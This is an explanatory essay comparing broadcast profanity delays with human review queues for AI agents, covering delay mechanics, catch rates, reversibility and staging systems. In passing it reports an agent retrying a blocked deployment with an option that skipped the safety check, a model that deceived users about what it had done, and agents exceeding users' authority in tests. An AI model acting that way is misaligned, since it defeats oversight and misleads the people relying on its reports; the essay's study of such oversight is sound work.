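# Time-Delayed Human Review of Continuous AI Output

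## What delayed review is and which AI streams it could cover

Delayed review holds live material for a short time before it reaches its audience, so that a person can check it and remove what should not go out. Broadcasters have used it since the 1950s, mostly for programmes that put telephone callers on the air. If a caller swears, a producer who hears the call as it happens presses a button, and the listeners, who are several seconds behind, don't hear it. The delay is the time between production and release, and dumping material means deleting it during the delay.

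An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools and choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. Agents now send emails, reply to strangers and buy things at any hour, and they produce some output that somebody would have wanted to stop at the last moment. Could a person with a button stop it, given a delay of a few seconds or minutes? Engineers first used this arrangement in radio, where its parts are easiest to see.

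### Origins in call-in radio

The broadcast delay began as a way around a telephone rule. In 1952 the station WKAP in Allentown, Pennsylvania, started a call-in show named Open Mic. According to Atlas Obscura's *How ‘Live’ is Live TV?*, federal privacy regulations then barred stations from airing more than one side of a phone conversation. WKAP's engineers taped each call and played it back about six seconds later, which legally made it a recording, and the rules permitted recordings as long as the caller heard a warning beep about every 15 seconds. Halper (2017), in *The Early Years of Call-In Talk Radio*, traces the beep to a 1947 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, which stood until 1972. The delay also let hosts cut profanity, and it stayed in use for that purpose after the telephone rule ended.

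Ed Harvey, who hosted a call-in show on WCAU in Philadelphia from about 1960, described the job in Radio World's *Talk Radio*. His engineers fitted a tape machine with a second head and gave him a key labelled "Panic Button", which cut off both the tape output and the telephone. Listeners got a few seconds of dead air and usually a brief explanation. Harvey had three and a half seconds in which to take in the caller's words, decide whether they were acceptable and react. Then came an "unfortunate incident" on a Monday night programme with the coach of the Philadelphia Eagles, after which the engineers halved the tape speed and so doubled the delay to seven seconds. (Harvey believed that nobody had done such a show before, but WKAP was some years ahead of him.)

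Memory chips replaced the tape in 1977, when the manufacturer Eventide introduced a digital unit that held 6.4 seconds of sound. Its dump button deleted the stored sound at once, and the unit then rebuilt the delay by lengthening pauses in speech.

Stations bought this equipment because they feared fines, libel suits and the loss of their licences, all of which Eventide's own history of the product mentions. The worry about licences was much older than the delay. Halper writes that in the early 1920s the government discouraged stations from even mentioning on air that a listener had telephoned, and most obeyed in order to stay in business. Bunker and Calvert (2016) explain in *Defamation Live* that US law typically holds broadcasters liable for defamatory remarks by other people they put on air, even when nobody at the station knew what the speaker was about to say.

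In April 1968 the station WBOX in Bogalusa, Louisiana, ran a call-in programme about narcotics with no broadcast delay. An anonymous caller said that a local doctor was writing the prescriptions, that a drug store manager was filling them, and that the drugs were sold at a pizza restaurant, and he named all three. The announcer asked three times who was calling, but the caller kept talking. The station's manager later admitted that he had known about delay equipment and had not bought it because of the cost. In *Snowden v. Pearl River Broadcasting Corp* (1971), the Louisiana Court of Appeal upheld damages of $5,000 to the doctor, $4,000 to the drug store manager and $2,500 to one of the restaurant's owners. Over the next five years, courts in Utah and Wyoming decided similar cases in favour of the stations, so the legal risk of broadcasting without a delay depended a good deal on where the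 station was.

### Three kinds of AI output stream

An output stream is what an agent produces continuously, with no natural stopping point. An editor can read a finished article before publishing it, but a reviewer has to check a stream while the agent is still producing it. Streams differ in what counts as a single item and in how long an item can wait before the delay itself causes harm.

Live speech or video is the closest to radio. The sound is continuous, so a reviewer has to cut out a stretch of it rather than reject a separate item. How much delay is tolerable depends on whether anyone is answering. A synthetic newsreader could run a minute behind without inconveniencing viewers, but in a conversation the other speaker would hear every second of delay as silence. OpenAI's current plans lean towards conversation. Its Dots, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy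 into dots* (2026) describes as "always-on agents", each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working on having them join meetings, where they would take notes and answer questions privately. The answers may well be typed, but the time constraint is the same as for speech, since an answer in a meeting is still useful seven seconds late but mostly not seven minutes late.

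Public posts and messages come as separate items, and most can wait a while. *A like is not a relationship*, by a developer writing as rulestack, describes an agent that replies to strangers in public under a standing rule that its owner approves every reply. OpenAI's Dots do similar work in private correspondence. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried one before the September 2026 launch, and *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the results. Newton's Dot turned down a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy and answered questions from a bookkeeper. A ten-minute delay would not have harmed any of this work, but a mistake would have been hard to take back once the recipient had read it.

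Releasing a command or purchase means letting it take effect, for instance by deleting a file or charging a card, rather than showing it to an audience. Dots can buy things through a feature called Wallet, which reached US subscribers to the ChatGPT Plus plan on 2 December 2026. The volume of commands can far exceed anything in radio. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent may work freely. The other 720 reached outside it, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. A command can also look harmless by itself and be a mistake only because of the commands before it, a problem that radio producers rarely face.

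### Default release, default hold and review after the event

Any such arrangement needs a rule for items the reviewer hasn't acted on. Under default release, the rule used in radio, an item goes out when the delay ends unless a reviewer stops it. Under default hold, an item stays back until a reviewer approves it. In review after the event, items go out without delay, and a person reads the record later to make corrections, apologise or change the agent's instructions.

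OpenAI has applied default hold to consequential actions since at least January 2025, when its *Introducing Operator* announced an earlier agent that should ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. Approval prompts in coding agents follow the same rule. Dots apply it to only some actions, since users define what the agent may do on its own. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the shop's price-match policy without asking permission, but it starts a refund request only once the user approves. Users can also watch background work in an activity view and, as Ortiz reports, stop or redirect it there. This is close to default release, because the work continues unless someone steps in. However, there is no fixed delay, so an email may already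 have been sent by the time the user opens the view.

The rules differ most when the reviewer is not paying attention. Suppose an agent answers email for a small letting agency and writes a message to one tenant that contains another tenant's bank details. The reviewer is on the phone and checks no messages for ten minutes.

With default release and a two-minute delay, the message goes out while the reviewer is still on the call, and nothing on the screen afterwards shows a problem. With default hold, the message is still waiting when the call ends, along with nineteen others, including one asking a plumber to come to a flooded flat. A reviewer who wants to clear that backlog may well approve all twenty in quick succession, which would send out the bank details with a person's approval. With review after the event, the message goes out immediately, and the reviewer finds it in the log that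 evening or, on a busy day, misses it. A reviewer who finds it can do little more than warn the tenant whose details have leaked.

Inattention is therefore invisible under default release, while under default hold it soon becomes visible because work stops. This makes default hold better for actions that are few and expensive, such as purchases. It suits live speech poorly, because the speech would stop whenever the reviewer hesitated. Review after the event makes most sense for actions that somebody can undo, such as an order the shop will take back. It also requires a record of what the agent did, separate from the agent's own summary. The day before the launch of Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. A reviewer would have learned little from that model's own reports.

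### What a catch requires

A fault, in what follows, is an item that the reviewer should have stopped under the rules the reviewer was given. To catch a fault is to stop it before release, and for that to happen four steps must all succeed:

1. The item reaches a reviewer while there is still time to stop it.
2. The reviewer notices the fault.
3. The reviewer judges it correctly.
4. The reviewer stops the right item.

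Items can fail to reach a reviewer. In the Codex snapshot, manual approval would have shown the user 720 actions and left the other 9,280 unseen, so even the most careful reviewer could not have caught a fault among the unseen ones. An item at the back of a long queue also goes unseen if its delay runs out before the reviewer reaches it. When an item does reach the reviewer, a fault can still be hard to notice. Harvey's job at WCAU was hard because he had to listen for forbidden words while conducting an interview.

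A libel case from Massachusetts shows how hard it can be to judge correctly during a short delay. On the day before a local election in 1975, an anonymous caller to the station WMRC in Milford asked whether one of the candidates, who was absent, had once taken materials from a building site and been questioned by the police. The host, Joseph Hyder, had a seven-second delay and an abort button, but he let the question go out. He later testified that he did so deliberately, because the public had a right to know about a candidate, and that seven seconds had been enough time to decide. A jury found the accusation false and awarded the candidate $15,000, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. In *Nicholas P. Pacella vs. Milford Radio Corporation & another* (1984), the Massachusetts Appeals Court agreed with the trial judge and observed, among other things, that nobody can verify a caller's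 statement in seven seconds.

Hyder and the judges were both right about the seven seconds. That is long enough to recognise a kind of remark and apply a rule about it, but far too short to find out whether the remark is true. A reviewer can enforce "no swearing" with a delay of seven seconds, but "no false accusations" would need a delay long enough for an investigation, or else a cruder rule such as "no accusations against named people". Many of the faults one would want to catch in an agent's output, such as a wrong figure in an email or a purchase the user never wanted, need checking. The case also shows that what counts as a fault depends on the rules, since Hyder missed nothing by the standard he had set himself, which allowed the call.

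The last step, stopping the right item, takes skill. Joe Snelson, a former president of the Society of Broadcast Engineers, told Atlas Obscura that the person at the button should know the station's policies and be "quick on the switch". A slow producer may leave an insult in and cut the host's apology instead. When several messages scroll past each second, a reviewer can easily select the line below the one they meant to stop.

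The catch rate is the share of faults that the reviewer stops before release. It is the product of the success rates of the four steps:

C = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that a fault reaches a reviewer in time, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities of noticing, judging and stopping it, each measured only among faults for which the previous step succeeded. The catch rate is the product of all four. If we assume each step succeeds 90% of the time, the catch rate is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To catch 99% of faults with four equally good steps, each would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time. If reviewers notice only 60% of the faults that reach them, improving the other three steps cannot raise the catch rate above 60%.

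A reviewer who stopped everything would catch every fault, so an arrangement should also be judged by its false stops, the acceptable items that the reviewer stopped. If 10 of 10,000 messages are faults, a prevalence of 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 80% of the faults and wrongly stops 1% of the acceptable messages will catch eight faults, miss two and make about a hundred false stops, or roughly twelve for every catch. The US Supreme Court warned of a similar problem in 1959, in a passage that the Massachusetts judges quoted: stations liable for candidates' libels might cut every faintly objectionable remark to be safe. Radio listeners miss only a few seconds of talk when there is a false stop, but at the letting agency a false stop could mean that the plumber never comes.

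## How a broadcast delay is stored, spent and rebuilt

Deleting a caller's insult often uses up some of the delay, which leaves the producer less time to react to the next one. How much less, and for how long, depends on how the machine stores sound and what it puts in place of the deleted part.

### From the microphone to the transmitter

Eventide's *BD600+ Broadcast Profanity Delay Operator's Manual* (2017) explains the process with an imaginary tape recorder, in which tape runs at constant speed past two heads. The record head writes the studio sound onto the tape, and the play head, further along, plays it to the transmitter. The delay is the distance between the heads, measured in seconds of tape. The BD600+'s factory setting is eight seconds.

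The real unit uses computer memory instead of tape. At the higher of its two standard settings, the BD600+ measures the sound 48,000 times a second, so eight seconds takes up 384,000 measurements per channel. The unit reads each one out eight seconds after writing it. The processor can move a "head" instantly, just by changing the memory address at which it reads or writes.

A dump moves the record head towards the play head, so that new sound overwrites the most recent stored sound. By default the BD600+ deletes four seconds. If a caller swears at 10:00:00 and the producer presses the button three seconds later, the memory holds everything since 9:59:55. The dump removes the part from 9:59:59 onwards, which shortens the delay from eight seconds to four. Listeners hear the remaining four seconds and then, with no gap, whatever the host says after 10:00:03. They miss the swearword, the second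 before it and the three seconds after it.

If the producer had taken five seconds to react, the swearword would have been outside the latest four seconds, and the dump would have missed it. A quick second press would still have caught it, but would have used up the rest of the delay. The delay also shrinks when the host holds down a "sneeze" button to cough. Nothing enters the memory while the stored sound keeps playing, so the delay loses a second for every second the button is held.

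### The bleep kept the delay and the dump used it up

Stations could not move a tape recorder's heads closer together during a programme to shorten the delay. Some ran the tape from one machine to another, and according to RIKLBLOG's *The Rest of the Broadcasts* (2021), by Richard Factor of Eventide, the "seven-second delay" got its name from the spacing between the two. Others used a cartridge with an endless loop of tape, which Radio World calls a "practical and dependable" alternative. To remove a remark, a station played a bleep or a short jingle until the offending tape had passed through the second machine. Eventide admits that the bleep fooled nobody, but the delay remained at seven seconds, so the host could take another caller afterwards.

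Eventide's digital unit of 1977, the BD955, made the opposite trade-off. Its dump joined the sound before the cut directly to the live sound, so listeners heard no bleep, but the delay fell to zero. If the next caller had sworn straight away, the word would have gone out live. Memory was too expensive for the unit to keep a reserve. Each circuit board held 0.8 seconds of sound, so the largest version needed eight boards for a 6.4-second delay. Stations could also buy versions with maximum delays of 1.6 or 3.2 seconds.

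The BD955 therefore had to regain its delay on the air by lengthening the gaps of a few milliseconds that people leave between words and sentences. Each lengthened pause slightly delayed everything after it. If the unit had added 20 milliseconds each time (an assumed figure), it would have needed 320 pauses to get back to 6.4 seconds. Factor (1978) pointed out in *A 6.4-Second Digital Delay Line, Uniquely Designed for Broadcast Obscenity Policing* that the delay could change during operation without altering the pitch, whereas slowing a tape would have deepened every voice.

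With moderate settings the announcer seemed to talk a little slower, but with aggressive ones, Eventide recalls, he might sound drunk. The method also depended on the speaker pausing, and a few announcers hardly did. Eventide calibrated the machine using broadcasts by one of them, Allison Steele, who called herself "The Night Bird". The BD955 sometimes added delay at regular intervals instead, which caused audible flaws.

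Its successor, the BD980 of about 1986, added delay at less noticeable points. It compared stretches of the stored sound to find where an insertion would be least audible, and could do so long before that sound reached the transmitter. Eventide's *BD980 Obscenity Delay* describes two settings, one that adds delay only in silences and one that also adds it within the sound itself, for music and fast talkers. A display showed the delay being rebuilt, so the producer at least knew how much protection there was.

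### Larger memories and a safe start

As memory became cheaper, manufacturers could let a dump remove only part of the delay. Eventide's *BD500 Broadcast Profanity Delay* (1999) describes a unit that held eight seconds but could delete as little as one second at a time, so a full memory allowed several dumps. The BD600 holds 80 seconds. In the example in Eventide's *BD600 Broadcast Delay*, a station divides this into 8-second segments and gets ten dumps, the first leaving 72 seconds. Sonifex's *RB-PD2 Stereo Profanity Delay* describes a rival unit that holds up to 55 seconds, or 18.5 at its highest sound quality, and also allows repeated dumps. Sonifex's *RB-PD2 Firmware Versions* lists a later software change that permitted several "in quick succession", presumably because stations had needed them.

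At its default setting, the BD600+ takes about 120 seconds to build eight seconds of delay, and proportionally longer to build a longer delay at the same sound quality. Building its full 80 seconds would take about 20 minutes. Eventide advises stations to choose a delay long enough for several dumps, but warns that a longer delay also takes longer to exit before a break or at the end of a show.

A programme starts with no stored sound, which is the same problem a dump creates. The station can go on the air without a delay and have the host talk alone while the delay builds, but at the default rate the first four seconds take about a minute. The "wait for safe" function is faster. An operator starts it four seconds before airtime, and the host begins talking immediately while the unit records. At airtime the station puts the delayed output on the air, so the audience hears the opening words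 four seconds after they are spoken. Until then the operator has to keep the unit's output off the air, because it carries the live microphone and listeners would hear the opening twice.

The default "safe" length is four seconds, but Eventide says the right length depends on the operator's reaction time and how complicated the forbidden speech is. A station worried about libel would presumably want a longer delay than one worried about single words. The unit can also control a relay that connects callers only while the delay is at least the safe length. If a dump leaves less than that, callers stay off the air and the host fills the time until the delay is long enough again.

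### Modes that fill the gap

A unit can avoid spending its delay if something else fills the time. The cheaper BD960, described in Eventide's *BD960 AutoFill Broadcast Delay Operating Manual*, goes back to the principle of the bleep. Its delete button replaces everything in the memory with a jingle, or silence, exactly as long as the delay. The unit records the host while the jingle plays, so the full delay is back when it ends. If somebody swears during the jingle, pressing the button again restarts the jingle and discards what the unit has recorded since the previous press. With repeated faults, the audience hears more of the jingle, but the station keeps its protection.

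Radio World reviewed the BD960, priced at $1,995, and criticized it for lacking a gradual way in and out of delay, noting that a deletion might sound less smooth than on more expensive machines. *BD960*, from the manufacturer Eventide, recommends the BD600 to stations that broadcast a lot of talk. The BD600+ normally rebuilds its delay by stretching the sound, but its panic button empties the memory and plays a jingle while new sound comes in.

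Television can cover a problem by switching to a second camera. Evertz's *HDSD9545DLY-PRO Profanity Bypass Delay System Instruction Manual* (2011) describes a unit that delays the main picture and a "safe" picture, typically a wide shot, by the same amount. The broadcast switches to the safe picture while the operator holds a button, and can keep the original sound if only the picture was at fault. Both pictures keep running, so the delay stays the same however often the operator presses the button.

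The Evertz unit also allows for the operator's reaction time. With a delay of ten seconds and a reaction time set to two, the unit switches eight seconds after the button press, covering what happened from two seconds before the press. This spares viewers an unnecessarily long wide shot. However, if the operator took three seconds to react, the first second of the fault would be broadcast.

### How fast the delay comes back

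For units that stretch the sound, a short formula gives the time without full protection. If a dump removes x seconds from a full delay, and the unit regains r seconds of delay for every second on the air, full protection returns after

t = x / r

With x = 8 and r = 0.05, this is 8 / 0.05 = 160 seconds. The value of r is illustrative, but it lies between two of the manufacturer's settings. The BD600+ default of eight seconds in 120 gives an r of about 0.067, while a programming example in Eventide's *BD600 Broadcast Profanity Delay Operator's Manual* uses 240 seconds instead of 120, which gives about 0.033.

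| Setting | r | Time to regain 8 seconds | 8-second dumps per hour that the delay can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD600+ default | 0.067 | 120 s | 30 |
| Illustrative value | 0.05 | 160 s | 22.5 |
| Slower example setting | 0.033 | 240 s | 15 |

Stations could choose a larger r, but listeners would begin to notice. At r = 0.05, each second on the air carries only 0.95 seconds of studio sound, so the programme runs 5% slow. Quené (2007), in *On the just noticeable difference for tempo in speech*, estimated that 5% is about the smallest change in speaking rate that people can detect. That threshold applies only roughly to radio, because Quené's listeners compared samples of speech directly, whereas a radio audience has no undelayed version for comparison, and lengthening the pauses is not the same as slowing every word. These differences may be why the BD600+ can run slightly above 5% by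 default. Eventide tells stations to choose the rebuild rate by listening, and to use a slower one for music or several speakers. A jingle restores a second of delay for each second it plays, an r of 1, because it doesn't have to sound like normal speech.

The formula also gives the highest fault rate a unit can sustain. Each dump removes x seconds of delay, which the unit takes x/r seconds to rebuild. If faults arrive more often than once every x/r seconds on average, they will eventually drain the memory, whatever its size. With x = 8, r = 0.05 and one fault a minute, each minute removes eight seconds of delay and restores three. A unit with an 8-second memory has only three seconds of delay when the second fault arrives. An 80-second memory has enough delay for fifteen faults, but only five seconds remain when the sixteenth arrives, 15 minutes after the first.

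A low average fault rate doesn't guarantee a full delay for every fault either. Suppose faults occur independently, once every 400 seconds on average, a rate the unit can easily sustain. About a third of them (1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%) will still come within 160 seconds of the one before. Real faults are also likely to cluster. An angry caller may well swear more than once, and a presenter at the 2003 Billboard Music Awards swore twice within seconds on live television.

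Large memories and small dumps help most with such bursts. Suppose three faults arrive ten seconds apart and the producer promptly dumps four seconds each time. An 8-second memory leaves about four and a half seconds of delay for the second fault and only one for the third, which is too little for most people to react. An 80-second memory still has about 69 seconds left after the third dump. The larger memory doesn't make the delay regrow faster, but it gives the station time to disconnect the caller.

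### What changes with text and commands

A dump uses up a radio station's delay because the station has to broadcast sound continuously. When a producer cuts eight seconds, later sound has to move forward to fill the gap, unless the station plays a jingle there. Messages can have gaps between them. At the letting agency with a two-minute delay, a computer can release each message two minutes after the agent wrote it. If the reviewer deletes one, the next message still waits its full two minutes, so there is no delay to rebuild.

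The computer can also pause the agent, though this somewhat hinders the agent's work, much as the relay in a radio studio keeps callers off the air. It can also stop the release clocks of messages already waiting, which a live broadcast cannot do without dead air. Synthetic speech falls between the computer agent and the live broadcast. A synthetic newsreader that generates sentences faster than listeners hear them can refill its delay quickly after a dump, but one that answers questions live has to wait for the next question, like any other speaker.

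Commands need more care because later ones may depend on the one the reviewer deletes. Suppose an agent has prepared a command to rename a folder, followed by several that copy files into the folder under its new name. If the reviewer deletes only the rename command, the later commands may fail or put the files in the wrong place. The cruder radio dump avoids this by deleting everything from the fault until the operator presses the button. That is probably the better default for commands too, even though it deletes some harmless work.

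Bursts still matter, because the reviewer can run out of time even though the stored delay no longer runs out. Suppose the letting agency's agent writes rent reminders to forty tenants within a second, all with the wrong bank details. All forty are due to go out two minutes later. A reviewer who notices at once and needs ten seconds to find and stop each message will stop twelve, and the other twenty-eight will reach the tenants. To stop all forty one by one, the reviewer would need a delay of 400 seconds. A button that freezes the whole queue would stop all forty at once, but it would also hold back the message to the plumber until somebody had sorted through the rest.

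## What a delay does to an agent that waits for its own results

The letting agency's agent could write forty rent reminders within a second because no reminder depended on another. In much of what agents do, each step depends on the result of the one before. A coding agent looking for a bug runs a test, reads the error message, opens the file named in the message, edits it and runs the test again. It can't choose the file until it has the message, so if a reviewer holds the test command for 30 seconds, the agent has nothing to do in that time.

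On a call-in radio show with an eight-second delay, the host and the caller hear each other directly and only the audience hears them late, so an hour of talk still takes an hour and the broadcast ends eight seconds later. An agent that must wait for its results to pass review is more like a host who hears each of the caller's answers only after the delay, so the delay is added to every exchange.

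### How the holds add up

Suppose a task has n steps of t seconds each, and every step waits d seconds before it takes effect. If each step needs the result of the one before, the task takes

T = n(t + d)

With 200 steps of 5 seconds and no delay, the agent finishes in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. With a 30-second hold on every step it needs 200 × 35 = 7,000 seconds, about 117 minutes. A broadcast of the same length would end 30 seconds late. If only k of the steps wait, the time is

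T = nt + kd

and with ten holds the agent finishes in 1,300 seconds, about 22 minutes.

Holding everything multiplies the time by 1 + d/t, which is 7 in this example. A fixed human delay slows faster agents by a larger factor. If a faster model cut each step to one second, the same hold would multiply the time by 31.

How much this matters depends on how long agents work without a break. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. At five seconds a step, that is nine steps, and holding each one for 30 seconds would stretch the turn to just over five minutes, which a patient user might accept. The longest one in a thousand turns had grown to over 45 minutes by January 2026, and the same holds would stretch those to more than five hours. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*,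 describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pieces of work after it stopped at 5 a.m. The same holds would have stretched that seven-hour run to about two days.

A reviewer who can release items early shortens the delay d to the time it takes to review them, but under default hold d has no upper limit.

An agent can fill some of the waiting time by running several tasks at once. Zhou keeps three or four sessions open. If each step takes 5 seconds and each hold lasts 30, an agent would need to rotate among seven tasks to stay busy. Each task would still take 117 minutes, and the reviewer would receive a new item every five seconds.

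### Which actions a person can take back

A hold is most useful on a step that nobody can undo. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task of 200 steps would include one or two such calls, and holding each for 30 seconds would add less than a minute on average. The share is low partly because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is reading and editing files. It would be much higher for an agent that answers tenants' emails. Claude also judged each call in isolation, so it could not detect whether several harmless calls together had a permanent effect.

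| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Delete it | Nothing, if nobody has seen it |
| File edit | Restore the earlier version | Changes that the version history doesn't cover |
| Deletion | Restore from a backup, or cancel during a grace period | The loss of everything newer than the backup |
| Payment | Cancel, return the goods or dispute the charge | Fees, or the whole cost if the seller refuses |
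| Email | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of what it said |
| Public post | Delete it | Screenshots, and the people who read it |

Payments are the hardest actions to classify as reversible or irreversible. A hotel booking may be refundable, refundable for a fee or final, and the agent's user may not know which. Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) also calls the legal protections murky when an agent makes a financial mistake. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), when somebody disputes a transaction, Google's payment protocol for agents can show what each party saw, but it doesn't help a user whose agent bought something without approval.

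Human approval can also fail to catch an agent's mistakes. *AI Agent Can’t Explain* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, who received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. The agent could not explain why it added four cartons of 18, but it pointed out that they were "in the cart you checked out". If so, Smith approved the purchase before it went through.

The type of action doesn't always determine whether it is reversible. Until late April 2026, the cloud company Railway kept a volume, the disk that holds a customer's data, for 48 hours after the customer deleted it on Railway's website. If a program sent the same request through Railway's API, the interface that other software uses, Railway erased the volume immediately. A Railway employee explains this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, to a customer who had lost a volume on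 13 April. Eleven days later, a coding agent sent the same kind of deletion request for another company's database.

### Holding only the steps that reach outside

The simplest way to reduce the waiting is to let the agent take reversible steps without approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to sort an agent's steps. Reading and searching need no check. Edits inside the project folder need none either, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can review the changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to an automated classifier, which replaces a human approver.

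Some users still have a person review certain steps. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare technology company Garner Health, one of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed, doesn't let the classifier approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at the business software company Gusto checks every call himself when the agent works on live infrastructure. In the snapshot of OpenAI's Codex, 7.2% of actions reached outside the sandbox. If only those actions were held, a 200-step task would have about 14 held steps and take 24 minutes.

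An agent that waits at each hold has built nothing on a step when the reviewer rejects it. The agent receives the refusal as the result of that step and chooses another. The danger is that the new step does the same thing in a different way. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the refusal, and stops the session after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. A human reviewer would also do well to watch the next few steps closely after rejecting one.

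Letting the agent carry on while a step waits saves more time, but the agent may build later work on a step that the reviewer then rejects. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent that tries to send an email is told immediately that the email is queued, and goes on working. Suppose the letting agency's agent queues a message offering a tenant the plumber's only free slot, on Tuesday. It then marks Tuesday as taken in the calendar and writes to tell a second tenant that Tuesday is full. If the reviewer rejects the first message, the calendar and the second message are both wrong, though each looked correct when the agent produced it. The reviewer now has to find everything that depended on the rejected step.

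An agent that gets no reply may mistake the hold for a failure and send the command again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested a closely related case, in which an outside service carries out an action but its confirmation gets lost. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. Without the confirmation, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. With a simple rule of retrying after any error, 53% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as charging a subscription twice. Commercial models were also less reliable at recovering than at completing tasks under normal conditions.

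The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the service recognises a repeat and ignores it. Sah and colleagues found no duplicates on the three test tasks where the service supported such keys. Services that ignored the keys mostly still produced duplicates. A review queue could apply the same method to held items, so that two copies of a payment show up as one. An immediate "queued" reply would also remove the agent's reason to retry, but it would lead to the Tuesday problem.

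### Working on a copy and releasing the changes together

An agent that works on a copy of the system can see the results of its own steps without affecting anyone else. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) implements this with software that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent edits or deletes a file, the software makes the change in a private copy, which the agent sees from then on. The software holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks the changes and the outbox together, then either applies the changes and carries out the actions in the outbox, or discards them all.

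The agent now waits once, so the 200-step task takes nt + d, or 1,030 seconds. The reviewer also sees the steps together. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal something derived from the key. Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows of this general kind. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45, and Cordon stopped it each time before it happened. Chen and colleagues designed both the tests and Cordon, so the result is better evidence of what a combined view can reveal than of how often Cordon would succeed in ordinary use.

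Tasks in these tests took an average of 25.55 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.35 seconds (23% longer) when the approver accepted everything, and 23.64 seconds when the approver rejected risky tasks, because the agent stopped sooner. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, Cordon's runs were about a quarter shorter than the unprotected ones, which implies a wait of roughly 12 seconds per task. That is very little time to read everything an agent has done, and a reviewer of a 200-step task would surely need longer.

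Rejection is also more expensive than it is with single steps, since the reviewer may throw away the whole task. If reviewers reject a share q of finished tasks and the agent starts again each time, the average time to an accepted result is

T = (nt + d) / (1 − q)

For a rough value of q, SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their users' authority in 19.2% of test runs. If reviewers caught and rejected exactly those runs, the 200-step task would take 1,030 / 0.808 = 1,275 seconds on average, or about 21 minutes. That is hardly better than ten separate holds at 22 minutes. If the reviewer needs five minutes to read the combined changes, the average rises to 27. (The comparison flatters the separate holds a little, because it leaves out the time lost when a reviewer rejects one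 of them. It also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to go wrong as the first.)

A reviewer would often prefer to remove one bad change and keep the rest, but that requires knowing which later steps used the bad change's result. Cordon records these dependencies as the agent works, although the basic choice it offers is still to accept or abandon the whole task. Without such a record, deleting a single change from the bundle can leave later steps relying on a result that doesn't exist, as with the folder that the agent never renamed.

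Abandoning a copy is at least quick and clean. In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Chen and colleagues discarded the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its task properly every time. Restoring the files with Git, the most common version control tool, left a median of 73 differences, and the task resumed in none of the 15 trials, because Git restores only the files it tracks. A more thorough Git clean-up removed the leftovers, but the task resumed in only 12 trials, because Git did not restore file permissions that the agent had changed. File edits are therefore somewhat harder to reverse than programmers tend to assume.

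The copy can't supply other people's replies, so an agent that needs the plumber's answer can't continue while its question is in the outbox. Staging works only between one outside reply and the next, which can be hours in programming and a single message in correspondence. Somebody else may also change the real system in the meantime. Atomix discards work based on outdated information, which avoids a wrong result but means the agent has to redo the work. Cordon can hold only what it can observe, so it can't protect against a plug-in that quietly contacts an outside service.

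### Undoing steps that have already taken effect

Some steps have to happen in the real world before the agent can go on. In Atomix's example of a holiday, the agent needs a real confirmation from the hotel before it can plan around the dates, so the system lets it reserve the hotel, flight and car immediately and holds only the confirmation email. If a later step fails or somebody vetoes the trip, the system discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order, so that it never cancels a booking that another one still depends on.

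Engineers call a cancellation of this kind a compensation. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) lists three ways it falls short of a true undo. Until the compensation runs, other people and services can see the original effect and may act on it. Some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensation. Even a successful compensation restores only an equivalent state. The traveller again has no booking, but may have paid a cancellation fee, and somebody else may have taken the room.

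Mohammadi and colleagues tested their system, Atomix, on simulated retail customer service, making 30% of the agent's tool calls fail. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) with no leftover effects. With most of the alternatives, it finished between 0% and 7%. One alternative, which saves the agent's state at intervals and replays the work from there, did about as well, with 16 of 30. The two differ in how they handle actions that cannot be undone. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

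That perfect score depended on someone telling Atomix in advance that sending an email was irreversible, and on a separate check that judged each email. Atomix keeps an email from being sent too soon, but a reviewer or another program still has to judge whether the email is good.

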